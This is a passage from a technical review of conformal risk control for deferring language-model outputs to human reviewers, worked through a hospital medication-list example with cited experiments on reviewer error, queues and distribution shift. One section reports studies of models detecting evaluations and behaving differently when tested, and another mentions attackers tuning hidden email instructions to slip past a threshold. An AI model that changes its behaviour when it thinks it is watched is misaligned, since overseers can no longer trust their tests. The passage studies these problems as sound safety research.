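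Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured both terms at Google DeepMind. An AI system and crowd workers each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. Jain and colleagues compared the verdicts with high-quality human labels. The system was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of the workers on 80.6%. They then deferred the 280 sentences on which the system's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. As shares of all sentences, the errors were:

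| Sentences deferred | System's errors | Workers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 0% | 12.3% |
| 280 (14.6%) | 6.5% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| All | 0% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

Conformal risk control would count only the 6.5% in the middle row. If the target for the total were 15%, releasing every verdict would meet it, but deferring every sentence would not. No threshold would meet a 10% target, since the lowest total was 10.7%.

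Deferral reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested this condition on a classifier that predicts when river water will be too warm for salmon. The classifier was right on 92.7% of all days and 93.05% of the deferred days. Deferring to simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while deferring to simulated reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

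The cost of a review makes the condition stricter. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile only if the chance q that the output is right satisfies

q < 1 − r − c/ℓ

where r is the chance of an error after review, c is the cost of the review, and ℓ is the cost of an error. With the earlier cost ratio of 20 to 1, the limit is 95% for a perfect reviewer and 87% for reviewers who leave an error in 8% of lists.

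### How accurately people review

Many analyses assume that reviewers make no mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does so explicitly to keep the analysis simple. In practice, reviewers miss some errors. According to the review article *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The article adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In the emergency department audit, one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed this, but the least experienced left it in.

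A reviewer who sees the model's answer may also be swayed by it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A hospital's reviewers might be more suspicious if they knew the system sends them only doubtful cases.

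Jain and colleagues tested what to show reviewers on low-confidence cases. Individual workers were right on 69.3% of the 280 sentences without help and on 73.3% when they saw the system's evidence (its search results and selected quotations). Also showing the system's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so it produced no clear overall gain. The combined system's total error fell from 10.7% to 8.7% when it used majority votes from workers who saw only the evidence.

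These effects changed with practice. In a later round, unassisted workers were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with its confidence score made workers less accurate. An estimate of H can therefore go out of date even if the model and the cases stay the same.

Hiding the model's answer does not fully solve the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 US clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Every clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions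 and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions selected for hiding, the results were:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this. The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain part of the difference. Still, it is unsafe to assume that clinicians are as accurate on deferred cases as they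 are in ordinary work.

Deference can also corrupt the calibration labels. If the hospital creates the labels by asking clinicians to correct the model's drafts, every error they overlook is recorded as correct in the calibration set. The clinicians who write the reference lists should therefore work without seeing the model's output.

### Limits on reviewers' time

The threshold also determines the reviewers' workload. *For the record* reports that clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations. At that pace, a hospital that receives 1,000 notes a day and defers 40% of them needs 30 hours of clinicians' time a day. If only 20 hours are available, notes pile up or clinicians check each one less carefully.

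In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) worked out the policy that minimizes penalties when deferred questions wait in a queue. In their main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an unreviewed error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrived per round, and the experts finished a review in 35% of rounds. If reviews were immediate, the best policy would defer every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the slower experts, this threshold is at most about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. Once the queue is full, at eight questions, the system has to release every new answer without review.

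This policy minimises total cost rather than keeping the error rate below a target. The two aims conflict when reviewers are busy. A fixed conformal threshold does not adjust to the queue, so it may send more outputs to review than the staff can handle. If the hospital then releases the overflow unreviewed, the bound no longer applies to the system in use. The hospital could instead delay the overflow until staff can review it.

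Busy reviewers may also make more errors. In the theoretical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers weigh the risk of an error in a draft against the value of their time, and they skip drafts that look safe enough. As congestion makes their time more valuable, they skip more drafts and give the rest less attention. The model suggests that H may depend on λ, because deferring one more note can lower the quality of review for the others, but it does not measure how large this effect is in practice.

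*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, and mixing known errors into the review queue to measure how many of them reviewers catch under normal working conditions. For the hospital, this test would estimate part of H, but it would not count errors that clinicians introduce into correct lists.

### Learning to defer

Research on *learning to defer* considers the reviewer's accuracy when choosing which cases to defer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. A system trained this way learns from people's past decisions as well as the model's. If deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model. A note with illegible abbreviations might have a low score, but there is little point in deferring it if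 clinicians can't read it either.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) extends this to reviewers whose accuracy changes as they handle more cases, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload.

A more elaborate rule can do worse than a simple one. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of uncertainty signal to predict the classifier's errors. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869). But under their main loss assumptions, with perfect reviewers, its loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for a simple confidence rule. Two learning-to-defer methods, adapted to a fixed classifier, had losses of 1.048 and 1.310. The training data had only 1,195 days with an error rate of 8.2%, which is little to learn from when a missed warm day counts as much as 100 reviews.

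Learning to defer also doesn't make the theorem apply. Even with the best possible ranking, raising λ reduces the total error only until the cases left to the model are ones it handles better than the reviewer. Raising λ further increases the total error.

### Calibrating with reviewers in the loop

The hospital can instead measure the combined loss directly and test it:

1. Clinicians write a reference list for each calibration note without seeing the model's output.
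2. Other clinicians review every calibration note as they would review a deferred one, with the same screen, message and time pressure. Comparing their final lists with the references gives H.
3. For each candidate threshold, the hospital averages A · L + (1 − A) · H over the notes.
4. It approves only thresholds that pass a statistical test that does not need a monotone loss.

For the last step, the hospital can use the Bonferroni correction, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggest for non-monotone losses. With 1,000 independent notes, a 5% target, δ = 10% and 20 thresholds, the exact binomial test allows 32 errors, compared with 40 when the loss is monotone. The 32 errors must now include those made by reviewers. Learn then Test also offers fixed-sequence testing, but starting from the strictest threshold could end the search at once, because deferring everything may fail the test. The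 hospital should instead start from the threshold that did best in separate pilot data.

The earlier repair for non-monotone losses, which uses the largest loss at any more cautious setting, would not help. It would count against the system the errors reviewers would make on every note, including notes they never see. In Jain and colleagues' data, those errors alone come to 19.4%.

If the hospital can accept its clinicians' current error rate, it can take the simpler option of using A · max(L − H, 0) as the loss, which counts only the harm that a release adds compared with a review. This loss never rises with λ and is 0 when the hospital defers everything, so ordinary conformal risk control applies. The expected loss of the whole system is then at most α plus the clinicians' error rate on all notes.

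Both methods assume that H is the same at every threshold. If clinicians become less careful as deferrals increase, the hospital has to measure H at roughly the workload the chosen threshold will create, and again if that workload changes.

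## What exchangeability requires and how deployment breaks it

Even with correct labels and perfect reviewers, the bound holds only if the losses on notes that arrive after calibration are exchangeable with the losses on the calibration notes. This is weaker than requiring the texts to be exchangeable, but it is easy to violate without noticing.

### The loss functions, not the texts

Each note has a *loss function* that gives its loss at every threshold λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the n + 1 loss functions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The texts can differ in any way that keeps the loss functions exchangeable.

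With the simple loss, every correct list has the same loss function, which is 0 at every threshold. A wrong list has a loss of 1 below its score and 0 from its score upward. The distribution of losses therefore depends only on how often lists are wrong and on the scores of the wrong ones. If the hospital opens a skin clinic, and the model makes mistakes there at the same rate and with the same scores as before, the change of topic is harmless. Even a change in the scores of correct lists would affect only the number of deferrals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, similarly note that in split conformal prediction, drift in features that a model doesn't use may barely affect the distribution of its errors.

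The fourth step of the proof assumes that, given the collection of n + 1 notes, each note is equally likely to be the new one. This can fail when the loss functions are not exchangeable. In the worked example with 20 notes and a 10% target, an error occurs when the new note is one of the two whose wrong lists scored 0.95 and 0.92. If every note is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of an error is 2/20, or 10%. If a change at the hospital makes each of those two notes three times as likely to be the new one as any of the other 18, the chance rises to 6/24, or 25%. If the change makes the two notes less likely to be the new one, the chance falls below 10%.

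### Shuffled logs, copied notes and conversations

Suppose the hospital shuffles a year of old notes, calibrates on half of them and tests on the rest. The shuffle makes the two halves exchangeable whatever happened during the year, because every order is equally likely. If a threshold's joint error rate rose from 3% in the first six months to 7% in the last six, it will be about 5% in both shuffled halves, and the test will not reveal the increase. But next January's notes were not part of the shuffle, and their error rate may be 7% or more. Experiments that use random splits therefore confirm the theorem without testing its main assumption. To look for drift, the hospital should calibrate on older notes and test on newer ones.

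Copied notes are common in medical records, and they don't break the guarantee if the new note is as likely as any other to be one of the copies. In the extreme case, all n + 1 notes are identical and the model gives them all the same list and score. If the list is right, the hospital can safely release it. If it is wrong, it is also wrong for every calibration note, so the hospital has to defer it under any target below 100%.

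Duplicates cause a problem when the calibration set is full of them and the new notes are not copies. If the set holds ten different notes, each copied 50 times, and the target is 5%, there are too few different notes to release anything, but the formula treats them as 500 and allows 24 released errors. One wrong list counts as 50 errors, so the threshold is set at the highest score among the wrong lists. A fresh note then has up to a 1 in 11 chance (9.1%) of being wrong with a higher score. With 500 different notes that each appear twice, the average error rate is 25/501, still just under 5%. A few duplicates in a large calibration set therefore barely affect the average, although statistical tests that assume independence may still overstate the evidence.

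The turns of a conversation are similar to partial copies because they share a user and a subject. Their order also matters, because a model that misreads a patient's second message may repeat the mistake in every later reply. The tenth turn is therefore not interchangeable with the first. One solution is to draw one turn at random from each calibration conversation. The bound then applies to a random turn from a new conversation, so each conversation counts equally regardless of length. Another solution is to treat the whole conversation as one case, with a loss such as the share of its turns that were released and wrong.

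The same issue affects the actions of AI agents, where Rahman and colleagues treat each field as a separate case. They acknowledge that fields from the same episode may be correlated, in which case the number of fields overstates the amount of data. They describe using one field per episode as more cautious, but did not do so for their main results.

### Steps and whole tasks in AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as searching a database, calling a drug-interaction tool and then writing an answer. Each step depends on the ones before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying split conformal prediction to each step separately gives no guarantee for the whole task, and that the agent's own actions shift the distribution. If the system releases a wrong search result at step 3, step 4 starts from an input that might never have occurred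 in calibration.

Even if the bounds on individual steps were valid, they would only loosely limit the risk of failure across the whole task. If each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is about 40% when failures are independent, and anywhere from 5% to 50% otherwise. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) aims to control the chance that at least one step fails. It distinguishes this from the share of tasks that the system escalates, since a step can fail without triggering an escalation.

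Whole tasks may be exchangeable even though their steps are not. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete *trajectories*, each of which includes the request, every action and its result, and the final answer. They give each step a risk score S between 0 and 1, where higher is worse, and combine the scores as

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

where T is the number of steps. Scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 combine to about 0.16. The system accepts a trajectory when the combined score is low enough, and the loss is 1 if it accepts a trajectory in which any step failed. The theorem then requires only that a new trajectory be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, and allows any dependence between the steps inside one.

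This reduces the sample size, because 50 tasks of 20 steps each count as 50 cases, not 1,000. The loss also has to match what happens after an intervention. Opoku and Banahene assign a loss of 0 whenever the system does not accept a trajectory, which is reasonable if a person takes over and makes no mistakes. But their interventions also include retrieving again and calling a safer tool. If the agent then releases a new answer, that answer can also be wrong, and the bound does not count the error.

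Some practical systems make no such claim. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a small local model that passes difficult steps to a larger one. Its scores are meant to be well calibrated on average over a validation set, and the system neither checks nor relies on exchangeability between steps.

### Changes in the inputs

In *covariate shift*, different inputs arrive, but the chance that the output is right for any given input stays the same. Suppose the hospital has fixed its threshold, and 2% of easy notes and 20% of hard ones end in an unreviewed error. During calibration, 90% of notes were easy, so the joint error rate was

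0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%

The hospital then takes over a ward for elderly patients with long drug lists, and half of all notes are now hard:

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 20% = 11%

The joint error rate has nearly tripled, even though the model is no worse than before on either kind of note. The rate exceeds a 5% target once more than one in six notes are hard. A shift towards easy notes would lower the error rate, but the system would then defer more notes than necessary. If the hospital can measure how the mix has changed, it can correct for the change by giving hard calibration notes more weight.

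### Changes in what counts as right

In *concept shift*, the chance that the output is right for a given input changes. Suppose the hospital decides that medication lists should no longer include drugs that patients take only when needed. A list that includes such a drug would now be wrong, even though the note, the list and the score haven't changed. If this raised the error rate on easy notes from 2% to 6%, the joint rate with the original 90/10 mix would rise from 3.8% to 7.4%.

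Monitoring the texts or the scores would not reveal a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, because the texts and scores stay the same. Only new labels can reveal it. Barber and colleagues note that such a change can produce either too many errors or too few, and that nobody can tell which in advance without further assumptions.

### Changes in the pipeline

*Pipeline shift* is a change in the system after calibration. The hospital may edit the prompt, the provider may replace the model without changing its name, or a search index may gain new documents. The outputs or their scores change even though the notes and the correct answers stay the same.

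*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies a case in which even the model's trained weights stay fixed. An operator can still change the scores by running the model with lower numerical precision to save memory, or by changing its *temperature*, a setting that controls how concentrated its probabilities are.

Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and its score is the probability of the likelier one. Halving the temperature squares the odds. A wrong answer with a score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, so its score rises to 0.94. If the threshold is 0.90, the hospital would have deferred this answer before the change but now releases it. Doubling the temperature lowers scores instead, so a right answer with a score of 0.95 drops to 0.81, and the hospital sends it for review unnecessarily.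 Doula and Mühlhäuser found effects in both directions and stress that a mismatch does not always raise the error rate.

If the hospital knows which settings it might use, it can calibrate a threshold for each and deploy the most cautious one. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that the corresponding rule for prediction sets is valid under every setting on the list. The rule also works for deferral because the loss never rises with λ. Pooling the calibration data from all settings gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average across settings and only if deployment uses them in the same proportions as the calibration data.

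A pipeline change can also break exchangeability before deployment begins. If the hospital rewrites its prompt until the model does well on the calibration notes, the model will probably do better on those notes than on new ones.

### People who adapt to the rule or attack it

The threshold can change which notes arrive. Clinicians may notice that notes in a standard template tend to skip review, and start pasting in the template from the last visit, including an outdated drug list. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies cases like this, where people alter their inputs in response to the deployed rule. Recalibrating on the new notes may not solve the problem, because a new threshold gives people a new reason to adapt.

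An attacker looks for errors that score well. Suppose a malicious instruction hidden in an email gets past the threshold 10% of the time. An attacker who can test ten independent versions has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. In Rahman and colleagues' hardest test, the attacker chose the least detectable of several successful prompts and used kinds of attack that were absent from the calibration data. Rahman and colleagues therefore use "certificate" only when exchangeability holds or they have recalibrated. For fixed thresholds under a shift, they report only whether the measured error rate stayed within the limit.

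Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial defence. If the operator can list the alterations an attacker might make, they can set the loss of each calibration case to the largest loss under any of them. Ordinary conformal risk control on this loss then bounds the expected worst-case loss. The cases must still be exchangeable before the attacker alters them, and the bound does not cover alterations missing from the list.

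### Calibration sets made of reviewed cases

The easiest labels to obtain come from notes that clinicians have already reviewed, but the old threshold determined which notes those were. Suppose the hospital has processed 10,000 notes. It released the 5,000 lists that scored above 0.90, of which 450 were wrong, and clinicians reviewed and corrected the other 5,000. The joint error rate was 4.5%, within the 5% target.

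If the hospital now recalibrates on the reviewed notes, it will see no errors above 0.90 because it has no labels there. The formula allows 249 released errors among 5,000 notes, so the hospital lowers the threshold until it would also release 249 wrong lists from the reviewed group. On the next 10,000 similar notes, it would release about 450 + 249 = 699 wrong lists, or 7.0%. If it recalibrated again the same way, the threshold would drop further, because the newly released lists would also be missing from the calibration data.

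Weighting cannot fix this data because it contains no high-scoring notes. The hospital needs labels for a random sample of the lists it releases. Other ways of collecting labels can bias the threshold in the opposite direction. For example, a calibration set built from complaints would contain too many errors, so the hospital would defer more than it needs to.

### Models that recognise a test

Calibration inputs may differ from live ones in ways the model can detect. For example, the hospital might replay old notes in one batch, with the names removed and the dates out of order. A model that detects a test could behave differently than it does on live notes, so the same text would have a different loss in calibration than in deployment.

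Recent models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which kind each one was. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. Part of the apparent signal came from the writing style of the model that had produced each real-use transcript, and Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six open-weight models, a simple probe of internal activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

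The evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found in 2025 that only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests under the two conditions. The same paper also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which a model's explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on what it did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that how well open models detect a test can differ substantially from how much their behaviour changes.

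*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some scenarios designed to elicit harmful actions, this made those actions more likely. *Evaluation Awareness*, a secondary summary of similar tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse, with limited effects on deception.

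If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is not strong evidence that the test leaves its behaviour unaffected. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which other researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. The model sometimes added them without mentioning an evaluation.

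Most of this evidence concerns safety behaviour, so it gives little reason to expect a large effect on medication lists. A threshold for harmful agent actions is more likely to be affected. In either case, the operator can largely avoid the problem by recording outputs and scores during live use and labelling a random sample afterwards, because there is then no separate calibration run in which the model could behave differently.

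### A bound on the damage

If the shift is small in a precise sense, the expected loss can exceed the target by only a small amount. Let the calibration notes be independent draws from a distribution P, and let the new note be an independent draw from another distribution Q. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

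It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. For losses between 0 and B, a bound follows in three steps:

1. Fix a calibration set, which also fixes λ̂. Since the new note is independent of the calibration set, it still has distribution Q.
2. For any number t, the event that the new note's loss at λ̂ exceeds t is at most TV(P, Q) more likely under Q than under P. The expected loss is the integral of these probabilities from t = 0 to t = B, so it is at most B · TV(P, Q) higher under Q. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove this as a lemma.
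3. Average over calibration sets. For a new note from P, the ordinary theorem bounds the expected loss by α.

Therefore

expected loss under Q ≤ α + B · TV(P, Q)

The overall error rate can come close to the bound. Suppose a new clinic supplies 10% of notes, and its lists are always wrong and score higher than any earlier list. If the error rate on the other notes is 5%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, just below the bound of 15%.

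The bound is loose for milder shifts. In the example with easy and hard notes, the distance between the 90/10 and 50/50 mixes is 0.4 if the text shows which kind a note is. Step 2 then allows the error rate to rise from 3.8% to as much as 43.8%, but it actually rises to 11%.

Letting P and Q describe loss functions instead of texts can tighten the limit, because calculating something from the data cannot increase the distance between two distributions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same fact for conformal scores. Suppose that 10% of easy lists and 40% of hard lists are wrong, and that wrong lists are more common among hard notes at every score. The distance between the loss functions is then 0.4 × (40% − 10%) = 12 percentage points, and the limit falls to 15.8%.

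Angelopoulos and colleagues give a different bound in their Proposition 4, which adds up a distance for every calibration case:

expected loss ≤ α + B · Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here Zᵢ is the i-th calibration case and Zₙ₊₁ is the new one. The version published in 2024 has the same sum. It arises because the proof replaces all n calibration cases with draws from the new distribution and adds a term to the bound for each replacement, whereas the three-step argument replaces only the new case. The sum allows each calibration case to have its own distribution. If they all share one, however, the sum is n times the distance between that distribution and the new one, so collecting more calibration data makes the bound worse.

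Farinhas and colleagues prove a bound that also allows the distribution to drift during calibration but uses an average instead of a sum. For independent cases and equal weights, it adds at most 2B/(n + 1) times the sum of the distances. With 1,000 calibration notes from one distribution, B = 1 and a 5% target, the three bounds compare as follows:

| TV(P, Q) | Single distance | Average (Farinhas and colleagues) | Sum (Proposition 4) |
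|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5.001% | 5.002% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 5.1% | 5.2% | No limit (105%) |
| 0.1 | 15% | 25% | No limit (over 100%) |

Proposition 4 also requires the cases to be independent, though its formal statement omits this. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the calibration lists are all right or all wrong, and the new list is always the opposite. Each case taken alone has the same distribution, so the sum is zero. But half the time the calibration lists are all right, and the hospital releases the new list, which is wrong. The expected loss is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target.

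If the hospital knew that the distance was at most 0.02, it could calibrate to 3% and keep its 5% target, but it rarely knows this. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the distance as impractical without the two probability densities, which nobody has for clinical notes.

Total variation can also be large when nothing important has changed. Suppose the hospital's scores have three decimal places and a software update adds 0.0005 to each. No wrong list now has a score that occurred before, so the total variation distance between the loss functions equals the base risk, perhaps 24%, but the error rate at any threshold has barely changed. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) avoids this problem by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In one of its examples, the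 total variation allowance approaches 2, which is useless because probabilities can't exceed 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov approach still yields intervals with 90% coverage in the limit.

For the hospital's simple loss, the corresponding quantity is the largest increase in the joint error rate at any single threshold, and it can replace the total variation distance in the three-step argument. But estimating it requires labelled notes from deployment, which the hospital could use to measure the error rate at its own threshold directly.

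## How far error rates have moved under measured shifts

Researchers measure how much real shifts raise error rates by calibrating a threshold under one set of conditions, applying it unchanged under another and counting the errors. In the most tightly controlled experiments, they keep the questions and the trained model the same and change only the settings used to run the model.

### Temperature and numerical precision

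Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks where the model picks from a fixed list of answers. They ran each model in twelve configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision (16-bit, 8-bit and a 4-bit format called nf4) with temperatures of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. In each configuration they calibrated prediction sets that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They then used all twelve thresholds on models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. Averaged over the eight models, the sets contained the right answer this often:

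| Benchmark | Calibrated in the deployment configuration | Average over the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Temperature can do this because it rescales the model's probabilities. A model first gives each candidate answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If there are two candidates and their logits differ by 2, the higher one gets a probability of

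1 / (1 + e^(−2/T))

where T is the temperature. That is 73% at T = 2 and 98% at T = 0.5. Suppose the lower candidate is the right answer. Its probability drops from 27% to 2%, so its nonconformity score (one minus that probability) rises from 0.73 to 0.98. With a cutoff of 0.80 calibrated at T = 2, the set would have included the right answer before the change but would now leave it out. The sets on MMLU-Pro shrank accordingly. They held 7.1 options on average when calibration matched deployment and 4.0 when it did not.

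The table shows an unfavourable case because the deployment temperature was the lowest of the four, so every calibration at a different temperature used flatter probabilities. On MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, average coverage under mismatched calibration was below the target for all eight models. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures at 4-bit precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84.2% under mismatched calibration and 71.9% under the worst calibration.

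The effect also varied between models. On DBPedia-14, in the configuration used for the table, coverage under mismatched calibration averaged 79.9% for Gemma 2 2B but 94.6%, above the target, for Qwen2.5-7B.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either temperature or precision alone can cause the problem. The evidence is stronger for temperature, because nine of the eleven mismatched configurations in the table differed from the deployment configuration in temperature and only two differed in precision alone. The averages are therefore weak evidence of the effect of precision.

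These figures describe prediction sets and don't convert directly into error rates for a deferral rule. If the hospital releases an answer only when the set has one candidate, a set that misses the correct answer causes an unreviewed error only when it holds a single candidate. On MMLU-Pro, the sets still held 2.6 options on average under the worst calibrations, so many of the misses would have gone to a clinician.

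A lower temperature can also lift the scores of wrong answers above a deferral threshold, so that the hospital releases them without review. If the temperature changes the scores but not the answers, the joint error rate can't exceed the base risk, which it reaches when the hospital releases everything. For a model that is wrong on 8% of notes, the limit is 8%, whereas the coverage of prediction sets can fall to zero. In the two-candidate case, the temperature doesn't change which answers score higher than others, so recalibrating at the new temperature restores the old trade-off between errors and deferrals.

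### Later, harder and unfamiliar cases

Kotte measured the selective error rate of fixed deferral thresholds under three kinds of shift. For the mildest, Kotte kept each dataset in its original order, calibrated the thresholds on the first 60% and tested them on the last 40%. The order followed publication date for CoNLL's news articles and source document for TriviaQA. The selective error rate exceeded its target in 15 of 25 configurations.

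Kotte then oversampled high-loss cases by a factor of up to three, and the share of configurations above the target rose from 8% to 56%.

Both results come from what Kotte calls the original run, apparently before a correction to the method's threshold search. That run's main results, which involve no shift, list the best score for each model and dataset. The thresholds there released outputs in 74 settings and exceeded the target in 29 of them, so some of the 15 failures in the ordered data would probably have happened with shuffled data too.

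The oversampling result has a clearer baseline, since only 8% of configurations failed before oversampling, but part of the rise comes directly from repeating the wrong lists. If 5 of 100 released lists are wrong and each wrong list now appears three times, 15 of 110 are wrong, or 13.6%. The test shows how a fixed threshold performs when errors become more common, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

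In the third test, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another with a 10% target:

| Calibration → deployment | Base risk in deployment | Loss among released outputs | Runs above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| News → social media (finding names) | 40–53% | 0–67% | 5 of 6 |
| News → Wikipedia (finding names) | 43–63% | 0–100% | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia → search-engine questions | 75–84% | 39–56% | 4 of 4 |

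Fourteen of the 16 runs missed the target, and the two that met it released almost no outputs. But the base risk in deployment was at least four times the target in every run. Under the deferral floor, even a perfect score would have required deferring between 33% and 82% of the outputs. The 14 failures therefore combine the effect of carrying the threshold over to a new task with the difficulty of that task, so they are weak evidence of what would happen on a new dataset where the model still did well.

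Qwen models account for 11 of the 16 runs, and Kotte lists no approved threshold at a 10% target for any Qwen model on either calibration dataset. The thresholds in those 11 runs had apparently not passed the test on their own calibration data either.

The scores were still somewhat useful on the search-engine questions, where the released answers were wrong less often than the model's answers overall. For finding names, the released outputs had a higher average loss than the full dataset in four runs. One of these was the run with a loss of 100%, possibly because very few outputs were released.

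Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, ran a broader test on models that choose from a list of options, as when software routes a customer's message. They used Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and Phi-4-mini. The shifts included new subjects, changes in how often each option was right, requests that fitted none of the options, and option lists that were reordered or reworded. They targeted a selective error rate of 10% and approved thresholds by fixed-sequence testing with δ = 10%.

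When the score was the probability of the model's top answer, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. With a learned score that combined several signs of uncertainty, it exceeded the target in 3 to 5. Without any shift, the guarantee would allow about 3 of 27 thresholds to have a true error rate above the target. The learned score therefore came close to the intended failure rate on data unlike its main calibration set, while the error rate with the simpler score could exceed the target much more often.

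Saeed and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for both scores on the original tasks pooled with two extra datasets that represented future shifts. They also used the extra datasets to train the learned score. A hospital that calibrated only on its usual notes might get worse results.

A change in the mix of cases can be enough to push error rates past their limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed the proportions of different groups of multiple-choice questions after calibrating a single threshold. The error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials on resampled data. The abstract suggests that this figure refers to the overall error rate, but the introduction refers to the error rate within groups. If the introduction is right, the overall rate may have exceeded the limit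 less often. The figure also doesn't show how large the violations were.

### Coverage across subjects and languages

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how ordinary prediction sets perform when the subject changes. They divided questions from the MMLU exam benchmark into 17 subjects, then calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs. They tested 16 open models, including the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families, with a target of 90% coverage.

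Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, the median over all pairs was below 90%, so more than half of the pairs missed the target.

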